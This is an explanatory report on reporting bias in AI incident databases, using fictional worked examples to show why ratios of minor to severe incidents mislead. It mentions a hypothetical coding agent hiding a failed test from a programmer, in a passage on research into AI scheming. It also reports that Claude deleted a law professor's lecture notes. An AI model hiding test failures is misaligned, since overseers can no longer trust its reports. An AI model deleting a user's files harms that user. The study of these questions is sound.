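# Reporting bias and shifting detection rates in AI incident databases

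## What do AI incident databases record, and why compare minor incidents with severe ones?

An AI incident database is a public collection of records of events in which an AI system harmed someone or something, or nearly did, such as a driverless taxi hitting a cyclist, a chatbot giving a customer the wrong fare, or a swindler using a cloned voice to deceive a parent. Researchers, companies and governments read these records to learn how AI systems fail in ordinary use. Some also compare the number of minor incidents with the number of severe ones to try to learn whether AI is becoming more dangerous. But a database includes only the failures that somebody noticed, linked to AI, made public and submitted to it. The likelihood of all this happening differs between minor and severe failures, and it changes from year to year.

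### One event, four reports

The AI Incident Database (AIID) is a free, human-edited archive of such events, built mostly from news reports. *Incident 1543* is a typical record. On 1 March 2026, as emergency crews responded to a mass shooting on West Sixth Street in Austin, Texas, a driverless Waymo taxi on its way to collect a passenger reportedly stopped across the street and briefly blocked an ambulance. The AI Incident Database (2026) holds four "reports" on the incident, its term for source documents. The record names Waymo as both the alleged developer of the driving system and its alleged deployer, meaning the organisation that put the system to use. The alleged harmed parties include road users, emergency patients, the medical crews and the Austin-Travis County ambulance service.

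In *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, Atherton and McGregor (2026) define an incident as an alleged harm or near harm event in which an AI system is implicated, and they add that the database does not rule on every factual claim. A near harm is an event that could readily have caused harm, but something outside the AI system stopped it. It is a near harm if a bank employee steps in just before a customer sends money to a voice-cloning fraudster, but usually not if a robot detects its own odd movement and shuts itself down.

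One incident can have several reports. A second newspaper story about the blocked ambulance, or a regulator's letter about it months later, adds a report but not an incident. McGregor (2026), in *Funding the AIID*, put the number of reports at over 5,000 in January 2026, when the incident numbers had reached about 1,360, an average of between three and four reports per incident. Counting reports gives more weight to events that many outlets covered. The counts below are of incidents.

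### What the AIID took from aviation and computer security

Sean McGregor, a machine-learning researcher, started work on the database in late 2018. McGregor (2026) recalls in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* that the first partner was the Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of companies and civil-society groups. A separate organisation, the Responsible AI Collaborative, later took over the database. It launched publicly in November 2020, together with a founding paper, *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2020). In the paper, McGregor argues that aviation and other mature industries collect their failures and learn from them, while the makers of AI systems have no collective memory and so repeat one another's mistakes.

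The AI Incident Database (AIID) was modeled mainly on aviation because of that industry's safety record. According to the database's *Defining an “AI Incident”*, deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970, partly because the industry keeps examining its own failures. The AIID also took from aviation the idea that an archive should include more than disasters. In aviation, an "accident" involves substantial damage or loss of life, while an "incident" is an event that substantially raises the risk of one. A small cockpit fire that the crew quickly puts out is an incident, but if it burns a crew member, it is an accident. The AIID uses "incident" for everything from a narrow escape to a death, so anyone who wants to separate minor events from severe ones has to classify them afterwards.

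The second model came from computer security. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) system is a public list that gives every disclosed software flaw a fixed identifier, so that engineers can be sure they mean the same flaw. *When AI Systems Fail*, Partnership on AI's announcement of the AIID's launch, reported that the list then had more than 141,000 entries. The AIID's incident numbers likewise let people be sure they mean the same incident.

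McGregor could not borrow aviation's legal duty to report. American law requires the aviation industry to report its accidents and incidents to the Federal Aviation Administration, but no comparable rule covered AI when the AI Incident Database (AIID) began, so the founders turned to the press. The AIID's *Initial Collection Methodology* describes how a research assistant, Sam Yoon, assembled the first records. Yoon drew keywords from lists of links that two AI researchers, Roman Yampolskiy and Catherine Olsson, had compiled, ran Google searches, and read the promising results on the first three pages. The collection excluded hypothetical and academic cases, and cases without real harm. The earliest records are therefore largely failures famous enough to rank high in a search engine. According to the same page, the collection should be treated as representative of "public incidents" and not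 of all the incidents known within the industry.

### Human editors and automated news collection

The other large source of counts is the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM), which belongs to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a commercial news service groups the world's press articles into events, and language models then sort the AI-related ones into incidents, hazards and unrelated matter. No editor chooses the stories. An incident involves actual harm, while a hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to harm. Like the AIID, a third collection, the AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies repository (AIAAIC), takes public submissions, puts them through editorial review and draws mainly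 on news and trade media, according to *From Incidents to Insights* (2025).

Many of the hazards in the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* (AIM) are worries about AI rather than near misses. Entries from November 2026 include Microsoft's lobbying against a ban on Chinese data-centre components and a German official's forecast of 800,000 lost jobs over fifteen years. Neither describes a particular occasion when an AI system nearly hurt someone. Classing such entries as minor incidents would mean counting worries as events.

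The blocked ambulance in Austin appears as one incident in the AIID and as part of two entries in AIM, which lets us compare the two methods. AIM's first entry, the OECD's *Waymo Robotaxi Impedes Emergency Response and Is Shot at During Austin Shootings* (2026), is dated 2 March, one day after the event, whereas the AIID created its record on 18 June, three and a half months after the event. The AIM entry also covers a separate event, in which somebody shot at another Waymo car with a passenger inside. The second entry, the OECD's *Waymo Robotaxi Blocks Ambulance in Austin, Raising Safety Concerns* (2026), came eight weeks after the first and combines the obstruction with complaints that driverless cars had failed to stop for school buses.

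Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual statistical survey of the field, describes the trade-off in similar terms. Human review produces better records, but it is slow and favours English-language media and highly visible events. The automated monitor works in many languages and catches much more. Both methods also distort counts over time. Slow editing leaves the AIID with too few incidents for the most recent months, while duplication can inflate AIM's count in any month when an old story returns to the news.

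### The headline counts

The AI Index gives 233 AIID incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025, a rise of 55 per cent. The annual number had stayed below 100 until 2022. The AI Index also reports that AIM peaked at 435 incidents in January 2026, with a six-month average of 326 a month, so AIM lists roughly as many incidents in a month as the AIID does in a year. Stanford HAI notes that both series show a sharp increase. Because both databases depend on the news, both counts would also rise if journalists began to write more about AI failures, which weakens the agreement as evidence that failures have become more common.

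Later figures show continued growth, though none extends the annual series directly. Daniel Atherton, who edits the AIID, publishes a quarterly tally of new records. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, counted 108 from November 2025 to January 2026, and the next two roundups list 109 from February to April and 148 from May to July. The total of 365 in nine months looks like a faster pace than in 2025, but the roundups count records by the date an editor created them, and many of the events are older. The last batch includes a wrongful arrest in Maryland from June 2021 and at least fifteen records about Kosovo, added after Atherton noticed reports of manipulated election videos there and worked backwards through the local press. Atherton warns readers not to take such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurred. Adding older events also changes the totals for earlier years, so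 the figures for 2024 and 2025 are not final.

AIM's running total, which includes hazards, was about 16,133 when its newest entries were dated 29 June 2026 and about 18,935 when they were dated 10 November. Some of this increase of about 2,800 in four and a half months may not reflect new events, because the OECD has also been reclassifying its older material.

### Why set minor incidents against severe ones

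Severe incidents are rare, which makes it hard to tell from their counts whether risk has changed. Suppose a type of AI system causes an average of five severe incidents a year. Chance alone would produce eight or more in over one year in ten, so a safety officer who saw eight could not tell whether anything had got worse. If the same system causes an average of 500 minor incidents a year, a jump to 800 is too large to attribute to chance. If minor and severe incidents stay in steady proportion, that jump also warns of an increase in severe incidents, possibly before anybody dies.

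The idea of comparing minor incidents with severe ones goes back to Herbert William Heinrich, an engineer at an American insurance company, whose book *Industrial Accident Prevention* appeared in 1931. Heinrich estimated that of every 330 similar workplace accidents, 300 injure nobody, 29 cause minor injuries and one causes a major injury. Safety trainers drew the numbers as a triangle with the single major injury at the top, and many concluded that preventing the less serious accidents would also reduce major injuries. The OECD used a related image when it launched AIM, calling the incidents reported in the media "only the tip of the iceberg".

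Heinrich's triangle has held up poorly as a general law, because the proportions depend on the hazard. People who touch a high-voltage line seldom escape with minor injuries, and people who cut a finger on cardboard almost never die of it, so a factory's overall ratio depends on how much of each hazard it has. The proportions depend just as much on who counts the minor events, and how. In 1969 another insurance specialist, Frank Bird, studied about 1.75 million accident reports from American companies and found ten minor injuries for each serious one, compared with Heinrich's 29. Bird's triangle also has a base of 600 near misses, but that number came from interviews with workers, because hardly anyone had reported near misses. Different interviewers might well have arrived at 200 or 2,000. The safety consultant Fred Manuele later said that Heinrich's original records could not be found,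 and that in American insurance data small claims had fallen much faster than large ones. If that is right, a company can reduce minor injuries for years while serious injuries barely decline.

Both objections apply with more force to AI, where a single database covers hazards that have little in common. Of the 148 records in the AIID's May-to-July batch, Atherton put 27 under scams and impersonation, 25 under political influence operations, 18 under robots, vehicles and other physical systems, and 11 under chatbots and self-harm or violence. In the AIID's *Incident 639*, a minor incident, an Air Canada chatbot gave a customer wrong information about bereavement fares. Such errors, however many there are, don't indicate that a fatal crash is coming. A driverless taxi that stops across a street is more plausibly an early sign of something worse, since a longer stop in front of another ambulance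 could lead to a death. An early-warning ratio therefore makes sense, if at all, only within one kind of hazard.

The ratio of minor to severe incidents also appeals because it can be calculated without knowing exposure, the amount of AI use in which harm could occur, such as the miles that driverless cars travel or the conversations that people hold with chatbots. A rising incident count is hard to interpret without exposure data, since twice as many crashes over four times as many miles is an improvement. For most kinds of AI, nobody outside the companies knows the exposure, and the substitutes are poor. The OECD notes that AI incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news even as they seem to attract more media attention, but that share doesn't measure incidents per mile or per conversation. The ratio seems to avoid this problem. If driverless cars travel twice as far and are otherwise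 unchanged, minor and severe incidents should both double, leaving the ratio the same.

This works only for the true ratio, which is the number of minor incidents that happened divided by the number of severe ones. A researcher using a database can calculate only the recorded ratio, which is the number of minor incidents in the database divided by the number of severe ones in it. The two ratios can differ greatly. If driverless taxis in a city block traffic 1,000 times in a year and seriously injure ten people, the true ratio is 100. If the local press reports 40 of the obstructions and eight of the injuries, and all of those stories reach the database, the recorded ratio is five.

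The people who run the AIID have become more cautious about such calculations. In its launch announcement, the Partnership on AI complained that researchers could not track AI incidents "at the population level", gave the changing rate of incidents in policing as an example, and offered the 14 policing incidents then in the database as a start. In the 2026 guide, Atherton and McGregor write that the AIID is "weakest when treated as a complete statistical census". They tell researchers not to present incident counts as comparative safety rates unless they have a defensible measure of exposure and a clear account of coverage bias. They expect the collection to over-represent wealthy countries, prominent companies and spectacular events, and to miss harms inside private organisations or in ordinary administration.

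## How can the recorded ratio change when the harms do not?

The same kind of failure can happen in two years and enter the database in only one of them. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes the six steps between an event and its record as a funnel with a filter at each step. An incident stopped by any filter is not counted.

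### From event to record

If a driverless taxi stops in a traffic lane for two minutes and holds up the cars behind it, the event has to meet several conditions to appear in an incident database. Somebody has to notice that something went wrong (detection) and realise that the driving system was at fault, not a flat tyre (attribution). Somebody has to make a record that survives, such as a video or a complaint to the city (recording). The record has to reach a person who reports it (disclosure), and the report has to get into the database (capture). The event also has to fit the database's definition of an incident (scope).

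The AIID relies on a small number of people to capture incidents. Of the 5,866 submissions that Mengesha and colleagues counted, 4,932 came from 123 named contributors. Most contributors seem to submit articles they happen to come across rather than search for incidents systematically. If a few of the most active contributors lost interest, the database could record fewer incidents even if AI systems failed as often as before.

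The recorded share, q, is the product of the chances of passing each of the six steps. The table shows this calculation, using fictional percentages, for the two-minute obstruction and for a crash in which a driverless taxi seriously injures a pedestrian.

| Step | What has to happen | Obstruction | Serious injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Somebody notices the harm | 50% | 98% |
| Attribution | Somebody recognises an AI failure | 50% | 90% |
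| Recording | Somebody makes a record, and it survives | 50% | 95% |
| Disclosure | The record reaches a person who reports it | 20% | 90% |
| Capture | The report gets into the database's intake | 50% | 80% |
| Scope | The event fits the definition | 80% | 100% |
| Recorded share (q) | All of the above | 1% | about 60% |

Each percentage applies only to the incidents that got through the steps above it. In the example, only 2.5 per cent of all obstructions are publicly reported (50% × 50% × 50% × 20%). Entering that 2.5 per cent in the disclosure row would count the losses from detection, attribution and recording twice.

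The obstruction has at least an even chance of passing five of the six steps, yet 99 in 100 obstructions go unrecorded. Mengesha and colleagues likewise write that reporting biases "compound multiplicatively". They expect databases to be most likely to include sudden, dramatic harm to vocal English-speaking victims. They expect slow and diffuse harm to be the least likely to be included, such as when a credit-scoring model penalises people in certain postcodes of a non-English-speaking country.

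Epidemiologists have estimated the probabilities in chains like this. *The Severity of Pandemic H1N1 Influenza in the United States* (Presanis, De Angelis and colleagues, 2009) estimates the chance that a swine flu patient who had sought medical care during the 2009 pandemic would appear in the official count. It multiplies the chance of testing, follow-up and reporting, estimated at 20 to 35 per cent from field investigations, by the chance that the laboratory test would find the virus, assumed to be at least 95 per cent. For deaths, it assumes an overall chance of about 90 per cent.

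For most AI failures, the share that gets recorded is guesswork, but for some it must be far below 1 per cent. Mengesha and colleagues extrapolate from figures OpenAI published to estimate that chatbots encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it, in about 4 million conversations with American users in 2025. They found 12 matching incidents for that year in the AIID. Some of the 12 cover a great many conversations, so the recorded share isn't simply 12 in 4 million. Still, the researchers judge that such a conversation has little chance of entering a database unless physical harm follows.

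### What cancels and what does not

Write M and S for the numbers of minor and severe incidents that happened. On average, the database will contain q_m × M minor incidents and q_S × S severe ones. Dividing one by the other gives the recorded ratio:

r = (q_m × M) / (q_S × S) = R × (q_m / q_S)

Suppose 10,000 obstructions and 50 serious injuries happen in a year, so the true ratio R is 200. With the shares in the table, 100 obstructions and 30 injuries enter the database, and the recorded ratio r is 3.3. This is one-sixtieth of the true ratio because a serious injury is sixty times as likely to be recorded as an obstruction.

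Epidemiologists face this problem with the ratio inverted, as a bias in the case fatality rate, the proportion of infected people who die. *On Identifying and Mitigating Bias* (Angelopoulos, Pathak and colleagues, 2020) derives the formula for COVID-19. Leaving delays aside, deaths divided by known cases tends towards the true fatality rate multiplied by the chance of diagnosis for an infected person who dies and divided by the chance of diagnosis for infected people in general. The estimate is right in large samples only if fatal and non-fatal cases are equally likely to be detected, which they seldom are. *Potential Biases in Estimating Absolute and Relative Case-Fatality Risks during Outbreaks* (Lipsitch, Donnelly and colleagues, 2015) lists influenza, Middle East respiratory syndrome and Ebola among the outbreaks in which analysts suspected that severe cases were over-represented.

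The level of r is therefore close to meaningless by itself. A trend in r can be more informative. Between one period and the next, the ratio changes by this factor:

r₂ / r₁ = (R₂ / R₁) × (q_m / q_S)₂ / (q_m / q_S)₁

If q_m/q_S stays at one sixtieth, r is sixty times too low in both years, but its percentage change is still correct. Mengesha and colleagues recommend comparing periods rather than quoting absolute numbers because a stable bias cancels out if the measurement method stays fixed.

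Any factor that multiplies minor and severe records equally also cancels out of the ratio. If editors fall behind and enter only half of the submissions of each kind, the example yields 50 obstructions and 15 injuries, and r is still 3.3. Exposure cancels too, because it multiplies M and S equally, so a ratio of minor to serious crashes can be calculated without estimating miles driven, which saves a good deal of work. To estimate how far autonomous vehicles drove on American roads, Mengesha and colleagues had to combine an industry association's annual figures with mileage milestones that Waymo announced, which gave them about 57 million miles for 2024 and 187 million for 2025.

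Growth in exposure cancels out of the ratio only if minor and severe incidents enter the records after the same delay. Lipsitch and colleagues give the example of an epidemic that doubles every two weeks, in which each death is recorded three weeks after the case. The epidemic grows by a factor of 2^(3/2), or about 2.8, in those three weeks. Because the recorded deaths come from an earlier, smaller epidemic, the fatality rate looks too low by that factor. Fast-growing use of an AI product would push r up in the same way if its severe harms took longer to be recorded than its minor ones, for example because they came out through lawsuits. Once growth slowed, r would fall even though the product had not changed.

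### Why better detection usually raises the ratio

A recorded share can't exceed 100 per cent. In the example q_S starts at 60 per cent, so perfect recording would multiply the number of severe records by about 1.7, while the number of minor records could grow a hundredfold. If everyone involved got steadily better at catching failures of every sort, r would climb from 3.3 towards the true ratio of 200 even though the cars had not changed.

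The table shows that q_m has much more room to rise than q_S. Raising the obstruction's chance of disclosure from 20 to 80 per cent would quadruple q_m. For the serious injury, the weakest step is capture, and even if the database captured every reported injury, q_S would rise only from 60 to 75 per cent.

Better detection can sometimes lower r. A new duty to report serious harm, with no matching duty for lesser failures, would do so by raising q_S alone. In the example, r would fall modestly, from 3.3 to no lower than 2. The fall could be much larger where severe harm is hard to see. Mengesha and colleagues consider the known wrongful arrests from mistaken facial recognition a likely large undercount, because the lists contain only people whose cases reached a court or the press. If q_S for such arrests were 5 per cent, it could rise as much as twentyfold. Even severe illness can go unreported.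 For Milwaukee in 2009, Presanis and colleagues assumed that a hospital patient with swine flu had only a 20 to 40 per cent chance of being tested and reported, hardly better than someone who had only sought medical care. The expectation that better detection raises r is safest for deaths and other harms that are hard to overlook.

There is some direct evidence that the AIID misses most lesser events. California requires companies that test autonomous vehicles on public roads to report every collision within ten days. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared these reports with the AIID's autonomous-vehicle incidents from January 2019 to February 2025. The AIID had at most four incidents in a month, while the state received up to 22 collision reports. The two monthly series had a correlation of 0.12, where 1 means a perfect linear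 relation and 0 means none. Shifting one series by up to six months to allow for slow reporting never raised the correlation above 0.2. The AIID's recorded share of collisions is therefore low and varies from month to month, and the variation distorts trends more than the low share does. The comparison is rough because the AIID also includes incidents outside California and failures other than collisions.

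### Three invented cases

The cases below all begin from the same year of 10,000 minor and 50 severe incidents. All the numbers are fictional.

| Case | Minor, happened | Severe, happened | q_m | q_S | Minor, recorded | Severe, recorded | R | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting year | 10,000 | 50 | 1% | 60% | 100 | 30 | 200 | 3.3 |
| False change | 10,000 | 50 | 3% | 80% | 300 | 40 | 200 | 7.5 |
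| Masked change | 10,000 | 100 | 2% | 60% | 200 | 60 | 100 | 3.3 |
| Fading interest | 10,000 | 50 | 0.5% | 60% | 50 | 30 | 200 | 1.7 |

In the false change, the same harms occur as in the starting year. Perhaps a city has opened a complaints line for driverless cars, and the local paper prints the complaints. The recorded share of minor harms triples, the recorded share of severe harms rises by a third, and r more than doubles. One reader may wrongly conclude that failures are becoming milder, while another, with Heinrich's triangle in mind, may wrongly see a widening base and expect more deaths. Fatality rates can mislead in the same way. *Regional Variability in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rate in Canada, February–December 2020* warns that a falling rate may reflect wider testing, which brings in people with mild symptoms or none.

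The masked change is more dangerous because r does not move. Severe incidents have doubled, but q_m has doubled too, which hides the increase. Severe records rise from 30 to 60 and minor records from 100 to 200, just as they would if the same cars had driven twice as far. If the cars drove no further, each mile has become twice as likely to end in a serious injury.

Correcting for only one of several biases can also make an estimate worse, as Angelopoulos and colleagues found with worldwide COVID-19 data from April 2020. Dividing deaths by confirmed cases gave a fatality rate of 6.9 per cent, but the confirmed cases included patients who were still ill and might yet die. Dividing deaths by deaths plus recoveries excluded those patients and gave 20.7 per cent. The second figure was three times as high mainly because health authorities, especially in the United States, were failing to report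 recoveries. A researcher who adjusts only for the under-recording of severe AI incidents could make an estimate worse in the same way.

Fading media interest can produce a false change in the opposite direction. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which assesses incident data for use in insurance, argues that individual incidents may attract less coverage as AI systems become routine, which would increase under-reporting in the AIID over time. If editors drop the stalled taxis first and keep covering the injuries, and r halves as a result, failures will look twice as likely to be severe.

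Something close to this happened in Milwaukee. The city tested people with flu symptoms widely in April 2009, but by 7 May it was recommending tests mainly for people with moderate or severe symptoms. About 3 per cent of confirmed cases were in hospital until 20 May, and between 6 and 8 per cent after that. The number of milder cases for each hospital case therefore fell from about 32 to between 12 and 16. Presanis and colleagues judged that the city was testing fewer mild cases, and they based their estimate of the risk of hospitalisation on the 763 cases up to 20 May. They could do this because they knew the testing policy; a virus that had become twice as dangerous could also have produced the same percentages.

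*Analysis and Methods to Mitigate Effects of Under-reporting in Count Data* (2021) sets out the standard statistical model, in which the number of true events varies by chance around some average and each event has some probability of being reported. The average recorded count is the true average multiplied by the reporting probability. Researchers can estimate only that product from the counts alone, however long the series. They need outside information or further assumptions to separate the two.

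### A changing mix of incidents

A general database covers many kinds of system, and its overall ratio can change even when the ratio for each kind stays the same. Suppose, again with fictional numbers, that a database holds 20 minor chatbot incidents for every severe one, but only two minor vehicle incidents for every severe one.

| Situation | Chatbots (minor / severe) | Vehicles (minor / severe) | All (minor / severe) | Overall r |
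|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 100 / 5 | 20 / 10 | 120 / 15 | 8.0 |
| Vehicle use triples | 100 / 5 | 60 / 30 | 160 / 35 | 4.6 |
| Chatbot coverage doubles instead | 200 / 10 | 20 / 10 | 220 / 20 | 11.0 |

When vehicle use triples, the overall ratio falls by over 40 per cent, although neither product has become more dangerous to use. When journalists cover twice as many chatbot failures of both severities, the overall ratio rises by more than a third. Exposure and coverage cancel in the ratio for a single kind of system, but not in the overall ratio. The overall r is an average of the separate ratios, weighted by each kind of system's share of the severe records. Vehicles account for two thirds of the severe records in the first year and six sevenths after their use triples, so the overall ratio moves towards their low ratio.

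The overall ratio can even move in the opposite direction to all of its component ratios. If both ratios rose by a tenth, to 22 for chatbots and 2.2 for vehicles, while vehicle use tripled, the overall ratio would still drop from 8 to 5. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

COVID-19 data had the same weakness. Angelopoulos and colleagues cite an estimate that people under 65 were 34 to 73 times less likely to die than older people. A shift in the ages of those tested could therefore change the overall fatality rate even if the risk at every age stayed the same.

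The mix of incidents in the AIID has shifted. Abraham and colleagues found 296 deepfake incidents in it up to September 2025, about a quarter of its roughly 1,200 incidents at the time, and hardly any were from before 2023. Reporting delays also shift the mix in the most recent months. Since 2021, half of the deepfake incidents have had a report within about a day, whereas reports on autonomous-vehicle incidents came an average of 170 days after the event. A few very late reports raise that average, but a count of the past three months is still likely to undercount vehicle incidents. Splitting the records by type of system removes the part of the problem that comes from differences between those types, but it leaves fewer records in each group.

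### Random error when severe incidents are few

Recorded counts would vary from year to year even if the true risks and the recorded shares stood still. If incidents occur independently of one another, the standard error of the natural logarithm of r is approximately

√(1/m + 1/s)

where m and s are the recorded numbers of minor and severe incidents. For the starting year, with 100 and 30, this comes to 0.21. The 95 per cent interval around 3.3 then runs from about 2.2 to 5.0. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the 30 severe records, and a million minor records in place of 100 would narrow the interval only to between 2.3 and 4.8. With 100 minor and four severe records, r is 25 and the interval runs from roughly 9 to 68. One more severe incident would bring r down to 20, and one fewer would lift it to 33.

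A comparison of two years contains the random error of four counts, and the formula gains a term for each:

√(1/m₁ + 1/s₁ + 1/m₂ + 1/s₂)

In the false change above, r rises by a factor of 2.25, with an interval from 1.3 to 3.8. The interval excludes 1, so the rise is statistically significant by the usual test. The change in r is real, but recording caused all of it. A significance test can rule out chance as the explanation, but it cannot show whether R or q_m/q_S changed.

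Mengesha and colleagues examined data on cyberattacks from the telecommunications company Verizon, which separates confirmed data breaches from lesser security incidents. At large financial firms, breaches made up about 87 per cent of recorded incidents in the year to October 2024 and about 96 per cent in the following year. That works out at roughly 17 lesser incidents to 117 breaches in the first year and two to 50 in the second, so the ratio of lesser incidents to breaches fell by almost three quarters. With only two lesser incidents in the second year, chance could account for the whole fall. The ratio also looks suspiciously low in both years, since it would mean that nearly every attack on a large bank succeeds. The more likely explanation, according to Mengesha and colleagues, is that firms have to disclose breaches but deal with most other attacks internally.

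When their program searches an incident database, it reports no conclusion about a trend if either period has fewer than three full matches. This minimum is low, because a rise from three incidents to six is compatible with anything from a halving of the underlying rate to an eightfold increase.

The real intervals should be wider than all of these because AI incidents aren't independent. One fraud ring can produce a dozen incidents, and one editor can add as many to the database by spending a week on a single country's press, as Atherton did with Kosovo.

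### When there are no severe incidents on record

If the database contains no severe incidents, r is undefined because calculating it would require dividing by zero. The usual remedy is to invert the ratio and find an upper bound on the number of severe incidents per minor one. If the expected number of severe records is three, the chance of finding none is e⁻³, or about 5 per cent, and a higher expected number makes that chance smaller. Zero severe records therefore give a 95 per cent upper bound of three on the expected number. Dividing this bound by n, the number of recorded minor incidents, gives an upper bound of about 3/n severe records per minor record.

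A database with 100 minor records and no severe ones gives a bound of 3 per cent. If q_m doubles from 1 to 2 per cent while the number of actual minor incidents stays at 10,000, the database has 200 minor records and the bound drops to 1.5 per cent. The system looks twice as safe, but the evidence about severe harm has not changed. There are still no severe records, so their expected number is still up to three. If q_S is 60 per cent, this allows for about five actual severe incidents (three is 60 per cent of five), however many minor records there are.

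The mistake causes problems when somebody uses the bound to forecast. Suppose an insurer takes the 1.5 per cent bound from a year of strong press interest, when q_m is 2 per cent. The next year interest fades and q_m falls to 0.5 per cent. The same 10,000 minor incidents now leave 50 records, so the insurer calculates a worst case of 0.75 severe records on average (1.5 per cent of 50). But the severe incidents and their recorded share have not changed, so the earlier evidence is still consistent with an average of three. The insurer's worst case is too low by a factor of four, the same factor by which q_m fell. If the true average is three, the chance of at least one severe record is 95 per cent, but the insurer's worst case implies 53 per cent.

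All of this assumes that a severe incident would have had a fair chance of getting into the database. If q_S were 5 per cent, an empty record would be compatible with 60 severe incidents. Abraham and colleagues named the lowest of their six risk levels "No Evidenced Occurrence" and warn against reading it as proof that no harm occurred. In their comparison, the AIID had no autonomous-vehicle incident in 54 per cent of months, but by their account California received at least one collision report in each of those months.

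## How does media attention decide which failures are recorded?

Most of the collisions that companies report to California never reach the AIID, probably in part because minor damage such as a scraped bumper isn't newsworthy. Journalists pick stories that readers will find surprising, alarming or easy to follow, and a database built from press reports depends on those choices. Some of the qualities that make a good story raise the share of minor incidents that gets recorded (q_m), while others raise the share for severe incidents (q_S), and the balance shifts as the public gets used to AI.

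### What makes a failure newsworthy

Novelty mostly helps minor incidents get media coverage. In *From Incidents to Insights*, Isabel Richards, Claire Benn and Miri Zilka describe an AIID record about "Nothing, Forever", an AI-generated sitcom that the streaming site Twitch temporarily banned over a transphobic and homophobic comedy segment. Nobody was physically hurt, and the same segment from a human comedian on a small channel would hardly have made news. Novelty wears off, so a thousandth chatbot making the same sort of joke would get no coverage either.

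News outlets favour deaths and dramatic stories, so severe incidents are more likely to be recorded. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) expect news-based databases to over-represent incidents that are novel or emotive, centre on a human story, or cause measurable harm such as a death. They think these databases are ill-suited to tracking scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues aims that its users did not intend, because many cases so far are technical and have caused no deaths. If a coding agent hid a failed test from a programmer, safety researchers might learn a lot from it, but few newspapers would report it. The preference for deaths is a large part of why r is so far below the true ratio.

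But severe harm can also be undramatic. Another AIID record concerns a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, which made far more errors in a hospital than its developer had advertised. A bystander can't film such failures, which come to light when somebody checks the tool's results against patients' records.

Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, describe the same slant in 1,331 incidents involving children, most of them from AIM. They coded 316 incidents as sexualisation and 131 as sexual exploitation, but only 79 as addiction or compulsive use and none as desensitisation, although their codebook has a category for it. They warn against concluding that sexualisation outweighs dependency. A faked nude photograph of a classmate gives parents, police and reporters something definite to act on, whereas a child's dependence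 on a chatbot develops in private and seldom produces an event with a date. If a researcher counts slow harms like this as severe, q_S will be much lower than it is for deaths.

Trivial failures are more newsworthy when they involve a well-known company. On 9 November 2026 the OECD's monitor listed an incident in which Anthropic's Claude deleted a year of lecture notes belonging to William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, who later recovered them. Many other people must lose files to software without press coverage. A death will attract reporters whichever company built the system. Fame therefore probably raises q_m more than q_S, so comparing companies by r would make the famous ones' failures look milder than they are.

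*Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares 1,901 incidents with companies' disclosures to investors, likewise warns that media-based databases over-represent large, English-speaking AI companies. Its sample consists of companies that file reports with the American securities regulator. OpenAI was outside the sample but had links to more incidents than any company in it except Alphabet, Google's parent. These totals don't measure the bias, since companies with more users will also have more failures.

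An identifiable victim can get an incident into the news, whether it is severe or minor. One AIID record concerns a French interior decorator who reportedly lost $850,000 to scammers posing as the actor Brad Pitt. The effect probably favours severe incidents overall, because people who have lost their savings or a relative have more reason to talk to a reporter than people who have lost a few hours. It makes coverage less likely for harms that affect many people slightly.

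The AIID's reports are almost exclusively in English, so a failure in Peru usually has to interest an English-language outlet before it can enter the database. A death is more likely to attract that coverage than a traffic jam, so outside the English-speaking world the language filter favours severe incidents. If editors searched the local press of more countries, r would probably rise. AIM covers more languages, but according to the OECD it draws on "reputable international news outlets", which may leave out many local papers.

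### Why the number of reports does not measure attention

The number of reports attached to each incident can't be used to correct for media attention, according to Richards, Benn and Zilka. They analysed all 962 incidents and 4,743 reports that the AIID held on 10 March 2025, and found between 1 and 58 reports per incident. The AIID's founders had expected many people to submit articles, so that the number of reports would reflect public interest. In practice, a single prolific submitter often supplies many of the reports on an incident. One such submitter described stopping when new articles no longer added anything interesting or when time ran out, so an incident with three reports may have been covered in only three articles or in hundreds.

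Even a perfect count of articles would cover only the incidents in the database. A stalled taxi that no journalist wrote about has no record, so the average leaves out its count of zero articles.

Richards, Benn and Zilka used the AI Incident Database (AIID) to study how people react when AI fails. They sorted the incidents by who was harmed and by whether the system's developer and deployer were known. Large technology companies were involved in 35 per cent of incidents. In 9.4 per cent, neither the developer nor the deployer was known, and four fifths of those involved deepfakes. They then read the reports on 48 incidents for which the AIID's editors had tagged a response. The tag was meant for official statements by the companies responsible, but 97 per cent of the tagged responses were something else, such as protests by parents, action by legislators or a remark a journalist had obtained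 from a spokesperson.

Finally, the researchers compared similar incidents to see which had provoked a reaction. In one case, pupils at a New Jersey high school circulated fake nude images of female classmates. The case drew 21 responses, and British outlets began covering it after the local council publicly acknowledged it. The researchers conclude that the AIID is a better record of controversy than of technical failure, and they avoid claims about how common any kind of harm is.

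### How coverage has moved from topic to topic

The AIID has published one study of the journalism it collects. In *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism*, Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian (2024) converted the text of reports about incidents from 1996 to 2024 into numbers and grouped similar reports. They were students at George Washington University and describe the work as preliminary.

In 2015 and 2016, the reports were mainly about racism and sexism in search algorithms, along with robots and self-driving cars. After 2018, coverage of robot incidents fell sharply while coverage of self-driving cars kept growing. By 2019 journalists had turned to systems with wider social effects, such as predictive policing, and in 2023 to ChatGPT and other generative tools. Chen and colleagues suggest that robot stories declined because journalists' focus shifted, which is plausible, but the articles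 alone can't rule out that robots were having fewer accidents.

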